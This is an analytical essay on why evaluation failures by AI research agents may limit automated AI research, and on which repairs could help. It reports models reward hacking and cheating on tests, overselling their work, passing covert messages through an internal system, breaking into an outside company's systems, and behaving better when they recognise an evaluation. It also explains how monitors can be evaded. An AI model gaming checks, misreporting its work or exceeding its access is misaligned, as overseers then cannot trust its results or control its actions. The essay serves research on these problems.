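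METR provides the strongest evidence against a large slowdown. It estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled while the company's models were overselling their work and cheating on tests. Those failures may have slowed progress, but they did not prevent the acceleration. METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

The public summary of that finding does not list evaluation as a separate bottleneck. Evaluation failures could still have an indirect effect, for example if poor judgement about experiments slowed algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for this. A search for limits that would prevent progress could also miss failures that reduced it by a third.

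The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where evaluation works best. If open-ended research skills had improved much more slowly, the benchmark scores would barely reflect it. The same failures could also do more harm once agents carry out whole projects without people to notice when a result looks wrong.

Companies' spending is weaker evidence that the benefits of AI research agents outweigh their failures. OpenAI has greatly increased the share of its research compute that goes to coding agents, so it probably doesn't think they waste most of it. But as Cunningham and colleagues note, a firm's spending on an input reflects the firm's own belief about what the input contributes. If agents' reports overstate their success, the company may believe them and spend too much.

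Comparing past and present progress also can't reveal a constant rate of waste. If Anthropic had lost 30 per cent of its research both before and after October 2025, METR would have measured the same doubling as if nothing had been lost, because the loss would have lowered both rates by the same proportion. If the waste had grown, the measured acceleration would have been smaller, but it could also have been smaller because AI was helping less.

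## Ways to repair the evaluation of research

Some repairs make a test harder to cheat or add a second reviewer. Others change what a model learns in training. Most work against known failures, and many become less effective as agents adapt to them.

### Hidden tests

A hidden test scores an agent's work on data the agent never sees, so tampering with the visible test or fitting the work too closely to it doesn't raise the hidden score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used hidden tests and found reward hacking in 73.8 per cent of optimisations on KernelBench, a set of chip-programming tasks, and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. To use hidden tests, the developer has to build a second set of tasks and pay for extra runs.

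In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Weco AI, built hidden tests into AIDE², a system that rewrites its own research agent. AIDE² changes the software around a language model, such as the rules for choosing which attempt to build on, but not the model itself. One agent proposes a rewrite, and the rewritten agent works through a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, seeing a public score as it goes. AIDE² scores the final answers on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if their average score beats the best so far. A rewrite that only helped the agent inflate its public score would fail this comparison.

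In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

| Agent | Average hidden score | Reward hacking rate on a new type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.703 | 55% |
| After seven rewrites | 0.778 | 32% |
| Weco's own agent, which people developed over two years | 0.749 | 39% |

The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of them, a weather-forecasting task, was unlike any task in the original set.

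To measure reward hacking, Srikanth and colleagues had each agent speed up small chip programs, then put those programs into the training code of real models to see how much of the gain survived. Across 38 combinations of program and training code, the final agent reward hacked on about 12 and the human-built agent on about 15, a gap that could easily be chance. The fall from about 21 to 12 over successive versions of the agent is stronger evidence, though they can't tell which rewrites caused it. One rewrite added to every coding instruction a reminder that hidden data would decide the score.

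These are a company's results about its own product, and they are noisy. A rewrite that wins by luck becomes the base for every later one. Two further runs also found improvements, but they kept only two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether a better research agent is better at improving research agents, as the core feedback loop would require. Over three runs each in that role, the improved agent's final score averaged 0.780 and the human-built agent's averaged 0.782. The difference is too small to show which is better, and more runs would have cost too much.

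Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because each score reveals a little about their contents. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents used such scores to work out some of the answers. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, withholds a final set of data until the agent has finished searching, which helps to separate robust improvements from ones that only fit the sample.

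A fixed test also limits how far an agent can improve. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving agents stop improving at a point that depends partly on how well the test measures improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method from the same group that is meant to avoid this limit, possibly with less compute. Some questions, such as which research direction is best, have no hidden answer to score against.

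### Repaired benchmarks and training tasks

Hiding a faulty test doesn't help. A developer can have engineers read each task and fix or delete the bad ones, but this is slow. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified took more than 800 reviews. If each review takes an hour, checking 10,000 training tasks as carefully would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. Agents could do much of this work. OpenAI's agent-led review of SWE-bench Pro came within seven percentage points of its engineers' estimate of the share of broken tasks, though the two reviews may have flagged different tasks.

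Developers can also block known shortcuts. When Cursor reran a coding benchmark with stricter test software, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2 to 82.0 per cent. Cursor's own model had the study's largest gap between standard and stricter scores on SWE-bench Pro, and the company says it doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for that model.

Fixing the flaws that let a model cheat in training can also keep its behavior from getting worse elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and told it about two ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other tests, which included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained on a version of the problems without the flaws did not get worse in this way.

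Training data has to be cleaned thoroughly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 15,600 answers that a stronger model had given to an arithmetic puzzle, following the common practice of keeping every answer that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these answers, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Several models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though they had not done so without those examples. One cheated in 96 per cent of its attempts. Others cheated rarely or not at all, so the effect depends on the model.

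Developers can also repair only the flaws someone has found. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed the problem in July 2026. OpenAI patched the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system to pass messages. A developer can search for flaws in advance by having one agent attack a test while another repairs it. But this finds only the flaws the attacking agent can find, and the next model trained on the test may be better at cheating.

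### AI reviewers and written criteria

When no test covers an agent's work, a developer can have a second agent review it. Ryan Greenblatt eventually used a planning agent that split each project into small tasks, had the results reviewed and assigned any missing work as a new task. He also had to remove possible excuses from his instructions, because agents that had a budget or thought they should hurry used that as a reason to stop early.

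In his Redwood Research post, he estimates that where the misbehaviour was worst, prompts and reviewers of this kind resolved about 80 per cent of one problem and about 50 per cent of a related one. These figures are one person's impressions. He had tailored each measure to the problem, and he thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well. Designing the reviewers therefore took up some of the human time they saved.

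Greenblatt also warns that any check works less well once agents optimise their work against it. If a system keeps whichever reports its reviewer likes best, it also selects for reports whose faults the reviewer tends to miss. Training has the same effect. Developers can catch some cheating by having an AI monitor read a model's written reasoning. But Rogero notes that if they also use the monitor's verdicts as training scores, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Keeping the monitor out of training makes its warnings more reliable, but developers then lose a way to correct the cheating.

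Reviewers catch more cheating when they know what to look for, so developers can give them written criteria. Shetty and Jain (2025) gave such criteria to an AI grader for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. The grader found that up to 30 per cent of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed. The model developer Poolside argues in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that graders must now also consider how an agent reached its outcome.

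For the researcher testing ordered text, the criteria might require each report to list every run and explain any that it leaves out. Her assistant's report, which dropped the unstable fourth pair, would at least have had to explain why. Checking this takes little effort, but someone has to think of the rule first, and a badly designed experiment could still pass. Criteria can also reward the wrong thing, as Claude's criteria for social harmony did when they favoured agreeing with users who were wrong.

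### AI help for human judges

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they could not judge well alone. For example, an assistant might search 10,000 lines of logs and point to the two runs that crashed, or two models might argue for opposite conclusions to an expert. This takes more human time than leaving the review to an AI, but a person makes the decision.

The help is most reliable when an assistant finds a specific fault, because the person can check it. If the assistant reports no faults, the person learns much less, since it may have missed something. A person may also have to search a long list of faults for the ones that matter, as they would have with the AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which mixed serious faults with many small ones.

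The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go. He doubts they would let average online workers evaluate new string theory research. He also suggests studying the process behind the work. Researchers could observe how a model behaves on tasks they can check, then estimate how far to trust it on tasks they can't. This fails if the model behaves better when it can tell that someone can check its work.

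### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, then removes that instruction before anyone uses the model. The method doesn't stop the cheating, but a model that cheats with permission is supposed to be less likely to learn to disregard people's wishes in general. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works.

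Telling a model during training that it may cheat takes only a sentence or two of extra text, and it has worked in several experiments. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on their tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues found that small models cheated almost every time with such an instruction and almost never after it was removed. However, Jose and Stastny cite another group that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

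Inoculation also doesn't recover the training wasted on cheating. A model that passes an exercise by cheating doesn't learn to do the task, and Khalifa and colleagues saw some models get worse at solving puzzles as they learned to cheat. Telling a model that cheating is allowed can also make it start cheating sooner. Greenblatt says that in practice, inoculation and similar methods have not overcome the overselling and cheating he sees.

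Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the idea in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. In interviews afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking even when challenged, which suggested the training had worked. But once the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had not seen the documents. A developer that relied on the interviews would have adopted training that made the problem worse.

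### Training on real use

Artificial exercises may never match the work that people want done, so developers could also train on records of real use. For example, a user might discover a week later that an agent's script never worked, a failure that a grader would have missed. Greenblatt thinks companies are fairly likely to train on such records, partly to reduce overselling and half-finished work.

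There is little evidence that training AI on customers' ratings improves the evaluation of research. OpenAI used such ratings to train a 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the update made the model more sycophantic. Later outcomes are a better guide than immediate ratings, but they take longer to collect. Training on them also rewards cheating that nobody discovers, so a model could learn to hide its cheating for longer.

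Real use also makes inoculation harder. The instruction that cheating is acceptable should be present while the model works, but a company can't put it into a paying customer's session. The company could add the instruction to the record afterwards, but the model would then learn from actions it took under different instructions, which Greenblatt expects to be less effective. The company can't always rerun the session with the instruction either, because the agent may have deleted a file or sent a message.

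### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI can also do some of the research into fixing AI. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias in language models with little human help. In a larger Anthropic study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix, including sycophancy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

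For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results and code, and continued until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours.

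Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. Suppose a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark, 60 per cent on another and nothing on a third. The ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero, so a method has to help on every benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

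The agents improved the score for all ten failures. In every case, their best method also beat the untreated model on a hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked with only one visible benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues then carried out the training. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

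Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The scoring makes that a serious handicap, because the whole score drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Luck also helps the agents, because their result is the best of about 150 scored methods. If scores typically varied by three points from run to run, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. The total costs are also closer than the hourly rates. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour, but five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the training chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

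The study also tested ways to keep research agents from cheating. Before each training run, one AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and another compared the code with the agent's paper. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the results, so it couldn't rewrite its account to fit them. A later scan of the agents' full records detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the detected cheating ended up in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

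In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been working to raise that score, so the score may overstate the improvement. It is also unclear whether any of the study's fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, when models can pick up reward hacking again, because Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

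### Whether checking can keep up with production

These methods can remove the checking bottleneck only if AI speeds up checking about as much as it speeds up the rest of research. Suppose agents produce 100 results, 20 of them faulty, and a person needs a day to check each one. An AI reviewer flags 14 of the faulty results and 8 of the sound ones. If the person checks only the flagged results, checking takes 22 days instead of 100, but six faulty results get through. Checking is then about 4.5 times as fast, which would raise the overall speed-up in the earlier 100-day project from 4.2 times to about 12 times.

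Now suppose the agents learn what the reviewer looks for, so it catches only 7 of the 20 faulty results. The other 13 get through, and checking takes just 15 days. This looks like progress to the company because the reviewer flags fewer results and the work moves faster.

A company can estimate how many of the results passed by an AI reviewer are faulty by having people check a random sample of them. A sample of about 200 is enough to estimate the faulty share to within roughly five percentage points, whether the reviewer passed 1,000 results or 100,000. Monitoring the reviewer therefore doesn't have to take more human time as the amount of research grows. But sampling will not find most of the individual faulty results, and other agents may already be building on them.

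Whether AI reviewers can be good enough probably depends on the type of research. Carlsmith notes that much research on making models more capable aims to raise a number. A program can check much of that work, so checking can keep up with faster research if the tests are sound.

Elsewhere, checking seems to be speeding up less. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers must still check AI-written code line by line because the models too often invent something that doesn't work. In the August study, the agents' work could be judged quickly because people had already chosen and validated the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep doing this. If agents exhaust a benchmark in two days, people will have to supply new ones much faster than they do now, or AI will have to design them, which models failed to do in METR's recent test.

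A better reviewer also can't shorten a check when the result takes time to appear. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since each test of a fix would also take days.

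## How much effort will go into fixing these failures, and which will be left

Most of the repairs use researchers' time or computing power that a company could use for its next model. Economists would still expect the company to make the repairs once poor checking limits its research, because a little more checking would then help the research more than putting the same resources into anything else. But a company responds only to losses it notices, and it cares most about those it bears itself.

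### How much effort the bottleneck should attract

Suppose a company spends 30 per cent of its research budget on evaluation, which includes building tests, running graders and paying people to check results. It spends the other 70 per cent on producing research. AI then makes producing research ten times cheaper, while the cost of evaluation stays the same.

The best response depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the company can use more of one input in place of the other. If it is 1, the budget shares don't change. If it is below 1, more of the budget should go to evaluation, because extra research is worth little without enough checking. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of evaluation spending to production spending rises by a factor of 10^(1 − 0.5), or about 3.2, from 30/70 (0.43) to about 1.36. Evaluation then takes about 58 per cent of the budget.

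The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. In every row of the table, production becomes ten times cheaper.

| Cost of checking | Elasticity of substitution | Evaluation's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.25 | 71% |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 58% |
| Falls to a quarter | 0.5 | 40% |
| Unchanged | 1 | 30% |
| Unchanged | 2 | 4% |

Demirer and colleagues estimated the value of 0.25 for AI output and human effort in ordinary software. AI research may differ, for example because a team can sometimes repeat an experiment instead of having an expert study it.

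Even a company that responds perfectly will check each result less than before. If it spends 58 per cent of an unchanged budget on checking, it gets 1.9 times as much checking and about six times as much research, so each result gets about a third as much checking. The decline in human review at the software company that He and colleagues studied therefore does not prove neglect.

In this example, the company's useful research grows 3.7-fold if it raises evaluation to 58 per cent of the budget, and 2.7-fold if it leaves the share at 30 per cent. Going halfway, to about 44 per cent, gives 3.4-fold growth. Most of the gain comes from the first half of the increase, so the company has a much stronger reason to begin moving money into evaluation than to go all the way to 58 per cent.

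People can do little of the extra checking by reading what agents write. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Checking a result doesn't require reading everything, but Lermen expects the gap to grow with the supply of chips. Most of the money would have to go to AI reviewers, better tests and the people who design them.

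### Why companies may spend less

Companies can't easily see how much they lose to bad evaluation. Suppose a repair would take a team 20 days and save it 30 days a year, but the team can trace only 10 of those 30 days to bad evaluation. It will decide that the repair isn't worth the time. Companies are especially unlikely to put much effort into recovering good ideas that they wrongly rejected, since these losses are the hardest to notice.

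Surveying staff doesn't solve this, because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers, as METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. A company could instead count the defects in work that AI has already produced, with separate counts for work that people reviewed closely and work they barely looked at. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this, but ranks it as the most laborious of the oversight measures it recommends to companies.

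Competition favours repairs that bring quick benefits. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. Suppose a better grader takes a team six weeks to build and then saves the team one week a month. The team will need to use the grader for six months to recover the time spent building it. If the team's next model is due in three months, building the grader will make that model late or worse, and the team will face the same choice before the following model.

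But competition also gives companies a reason to fix their research agents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the public version of the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan. By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this can't accept agents whose results it has to redo.

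Companies also gain more from a high score than from an accurate one. Customers and recruits see benchmark results but rarely see how carefully the benchmark was checked. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results voluntarily and perhaps to leave out weak ones. A company that makes its tests stricter may also lower its published scores relative to those of competitors that don't.

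Finally, some of the harm falls on people outside the company. The company bears the loss when a false result ruins a training run, but if a false result makes a dangerous model look safe, customers and the public may be harmed too, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In their September paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments support safety research where companies have too little incentive to do it, using tools such as tax incentives, grants of computing power, prizes and advance commitments to buy a product once someone has developed it.

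### Problems that capabilities research shares

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because evaluation failures also hinder research on making models more capable. Models already reward hack on the kind of coding tasks that this research depends on. Sycophancy could harm it too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company asks its AI for an overall plan for building more advanced AI, and the plan fails because the AI tailored it to the company's mistaken beliefs. He expects companies to work hard on problems that do them so much harm.

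Other industries also need better evaluation, because a company can't easily automate drug research or business strategy if it can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good. Carlsmith argues that if work in sciences such as biology is about as hard to evaluate as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, then evaluation methods developed for biology should plausibly carry over to alignment.

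How far the fixes carry over depends on how people judge the work. In the kind of research that is easiest to judge, they ask whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. People have a good record of answering such questions, because experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can do little except think the question through, and experts often still disagree.

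Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He is more worried about the conceptual part. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to grade new work. Those experts disagree about which existing research is good.

He also thinks shared problems offer only limited comfort. A company can usually retry a capabilities experiment spoiled by an evaluation failure, but it may not get a second chance if the failure leaves a serious flaw in a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. Methods reliable enough for capabilities research may therefore not be reliable enough for safety.

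Solutions from biology may also arrive late, because companies may automate AI research first and turn to biology only after their models have become much more powerful. By then, models might be more likely to scheme (secretly work against their developers). Companies might also never learn to evaluate vaguer work directly. They could instead train models on measurable tasks until the models became capable enough in general to do vaguer work well too, which would again mean building more powerful models first.

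### Greenblatt's four routes

A company can make AI good enough for capabilities research without solving evaluation in general. In an appendix to his Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt describes four ways to do this, some of which would help safety research much more than others.

| What the company does | Effect on safety research that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Collects good training data and labels for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to check | Perhaps little, except on work that resembles capabilities research |
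| Concentrates on easily checked scores and makes AI extremely good at raising them | None |
| Uses AI to help people judge tasks on which they mostly agree | Helps with some of it, but not nearly enough to leave the work to AI |
| Finds general training methods whose benefits extend to tasks that nobody graded | Probably solves most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

Greenblatt doesn't say how likely each route is. The first two seem the most natural for a company in a hurry, because they extend what developers already do. They could also remove the incentive to pursue the others. If well-defined scores are enough to keep the core feedback loop running, the company loses little by leaving the evaluation of open-ended research as it is.

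Greenblatt expects commercial incentives to help considerably but not to solve the problem. He expects companies to make fairly quick progress on failures that are easy to notice and measure, such as an agent stopping halfway through a task. He is more sceptical about progress on failures that are harder to measure, though he says he isn't sure. Companies also have little commercial reason to make AI good at the research he most wants it to do on its own, such as working out how to align systems far more capable than people.

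### How the forecasts stand

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a 70 per cent chance, approximately, that within a year the overselling, cheating and early stopping he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that they would be virtually gone.

Greenblatt's forecasts apply to work like his own, in which agents run for a long time on tasks near the limit of their ability. The tasks range from ones that are fairly easy to check to research that takes judgement to assess. The forecasts cover harder tasks as models improve, so a new model that behaves well on the old tasks doesn't prove him right. He was more confident about early stopping than about overselling. He separately predicted that similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree.

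The year ends in April 2027, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. The evidence from the first months is mixed. METR found heavy cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and in September Chan and colleagues still counted cheating among the weaknesses of current systems.

More encouragingly, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 showed little cheating in the study by Kirgis and colleagues and in Anthropic's August study of automated researchers. But neither study repeated Greenblatt's tasks, and Anthropic had taken unusual precautions against cheating.

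This evidence makes the 45 per cent look somewhat high. A great reduction remains plausible, partly because the forecast, as Greenblatt worded it, could come true even if agents oversold as much as before, as long as other obstacles became more important. But companies' efforts have failed before. According to Greenblatt, Claude Mythos Preview reward hacked on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. Earlier models had done about the same, and he guesses that Anthropic had been trying to lower the rate.

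### Plausible but poor research

Fixing the obvious failures could leave a company with poor AI research that looks good. Greenblatt calls this future "Slopolis", where even very capable models do sloppy work and present it well in fields where results are hard to check or experts can't settle their disagreements. The models may not detect that the work is poor.

At the start of 2025 he had instead expected "Hackistan", his name for a world where models cheat blatantly and in increasingly sophisticated ways, but people can often detect the cheating afterwards. He now thinks Slopolis is more likely around the time when AI takes over AI research completely. A company would find Slopolis harder to fix than Hackistan, because a poor argument can be an honest mistake and nobody can point to the line of code where the cheating happened.

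Greenblatt says that two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Jan Leike, have raised similar concerns. Greenblatt describes Wentworth's concern as close to his own, but he is more optimistic that some employees at AI companies will notice the problem and that countermeasures will help. Leike is also a leading advocate of automating alignment research. Carlsmith credits him with the idea of first building an AI that can safely do this research as well as the best human experts, then using it to solve the harder problems. Leike also worked on Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

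Better models might not end the problem because, as with overselling, greater ability may only make poor work more convincing. A company would have difficulty telling whether the work had improved, because that would require a reliable judge of conceptual research. Greenblatt thinks the solution will eventually require tests of AI performance on open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, and he expects such tests to be difficult to build.

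### Why safety research may fall behind

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, because capabilities researchers have benchmarks and automatic rewards. Alignment researchers study properties that are hard even to define, such as whether a model would deceive people or resist correction. They also have to answer conceptual questions, such as how a model should behave when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

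Lermen overstates how reliable capabilities measures are. He writes that models can't fake high performance, but they have done so in many tests. His main example of progress is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has abandoned as unreliable. But capabilities researchers have a better fallback, because they can test a new method by training a larger model with it.

In alignment tests, the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, which found signs in 29 per cent of transcripts that the model recognised an evaluation. The model mentioned this in about 1 per cent of transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more, which suggests that its normal scores were too favourable.

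This problem appears to be growing. In METR's *Notes* for 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. Developers could build more realistic tests, but these cost more, and the next model may recognise them too.

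Safety and capabilities research differ less sharply than Lermen's argument implies. Anthropic's agents have reduced sycophancy and other alignment failures by working to improve benchmark scores. Capabilities research also involves choosing directions and interpreting confusing results. AI could therefore speed up the measurable parts of both fields more than the rest. Safety would still be at a disadvantage if more of its important questions were hard to measure.

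Nobody has good measurements of whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this was unclear. They recommend that companies survey both kinds of team and test AI separately on safety and capabilities tasks.

Greenblatt thinks the behaviour he describes currently harms safety research only modestly more than capabilities research, but he expects the difference to grow as companies fix the parts that matter commercially. Suppose evaluation failures now waste 30 per cent of capabilities research and 40 per cent of safety research, and repairs reduce the waste to 10 and 35 per cent. Useful capabilities research would rise by about 29 per cent and useful safety research by about 8 per cent, so safety would fall further behind even though both fields had improved.

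### What the spending figures show

Public budget figures are too coarse to show whether effort is moving to the bottleneck. The most detailed come from Anthropic. In a sample week in July 2026, the company devoted 6 per cent of its research and development compute to safety, according to The Indian Express. Safety received 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research.

The second figure is some evidence that companies don't use their agents mostly to speed up capabilities at the expense of safety, since safety's share of AI-driven work was twice its share overall. But the difference may only mean that safety teams do fewer large training runs, so agents account for more of those teams' compute. The week measured may also be unrepresentative. Neither figure measures work on evaluation specifically, because safety research includes other things, and a capabilities team that improves a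 grader probably wouldn't count as a safety team.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If safety received 6 per cent of that, it got about $360 million of computing in six months. This figure is rough because the two sources may define research differently.

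Chips used to check research can't also serve customers or train the next model. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar spent serving them. The next customer may bring in less than the average one, but a research manager who asks for chips to repeat old experiments is competing with a very profitable use of them.

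The available accounts of Anthropic's prospectus don't show how much the company spends on graders, training tasks or checking results. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. The Indian Express found no figure for safety spending in the draft version. Anthropic did say in the draft that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people, and that the returns on safety research are unclear.

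Staffing figures are no more informative. thezvi gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, but that doesn't show how many people check research or whether anyone has moved into that work. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure at $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025. The remaining $5.32 billion combines salaries with marketing and other costs.

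Companies have shown some willingness to accept setbacks for the sake of reliable evaluations and security. OpenAI had engineers audit two coding benchmarks and published results that made its own past scores look less reliable. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. thezvi believes Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety in the prospectus. He also notes that the only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone is hosting outside evaluators, and that it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

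These examples don't show whether effort is near the optimal level in the simple model. Testing this would require a company to report what it spent on evaluation in at least two years, and how much cheaper AI had made the rest of its research.

### Whether safety researchers should work on the repairs

People who mainly care about safety may hesitate to make research agents more reliable, because the same fixes help companies build more capable models. Greenblatt thinks faster progress in capabilities is bad, and that making AI companies more successful generally contributes to it. If a company would soon have made a fix anyway, a safety researcher who makes it first mostly just gets it to the company sooner.

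However, poor reliability doesn't make a capable model safe. Greenblatt argues that the risk of scheming depends mostly on a model's underlying capability, and much less on how hard it tries to do good work. If agents do careless safety research, developers need a more capable and therefore riskier model to get the same amount of useful help. Better evaluation would let them get more safety research from a model of any given capability.

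Safety researchers may also eventually have to rely on AI for nearly all of their work, perhaps soon after AI takes over capabilities research. Greenblatt expects this because people would be too slow and unable to judge much of the research themselves. Handing the work over to models that produce plausible but poor research could be catastrophic. Companies might also fail to fix evaluation failures in time, even where they would profit from doing so.

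The effect depends on which repair a researcher chooses. Suppose capabilities researchers will build a dangerous kind of model in 24 months, and safety researchers need 30 months to learn how to control it.

| Repair | Dangerous model | Safety method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Makes both kinds of research 25% faster | 19.2 months | 24 months | 4.8 months |
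| Makes safety research 25% faster and capabilities research 5% faster | 22.9 months | 24 months | 1.1 months |

The general repair narrows the gap slightly, but it leaves governments and the public with almost five months less to prepare. The targeted repair narrows the gap much more and shortens their preparation time by only about one month.

Greenblatt therefore recommends that safety researchers concentrate on work that is very hard to check, especially conceptual research, and leave ordinary software engineering to the companies. He also thinks it is promising to push companies to shift some effort from raising capabilities to reducing sloppy work. This might be better than fixing the problem for them, since it would take people and chips away from capabilities research.

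It's hard to predict which repairs will mostly help safety. A method for judging philosophical arguments, for example, might also help a company choose its next research direction. Carlsmith acknowledges that this overlap may worry alignment researchers, but he also takes comfort from it, because it gives companies a reason to pay for work needed for safety. Greenblatt says he isn't confident about exactly what researchers should do.
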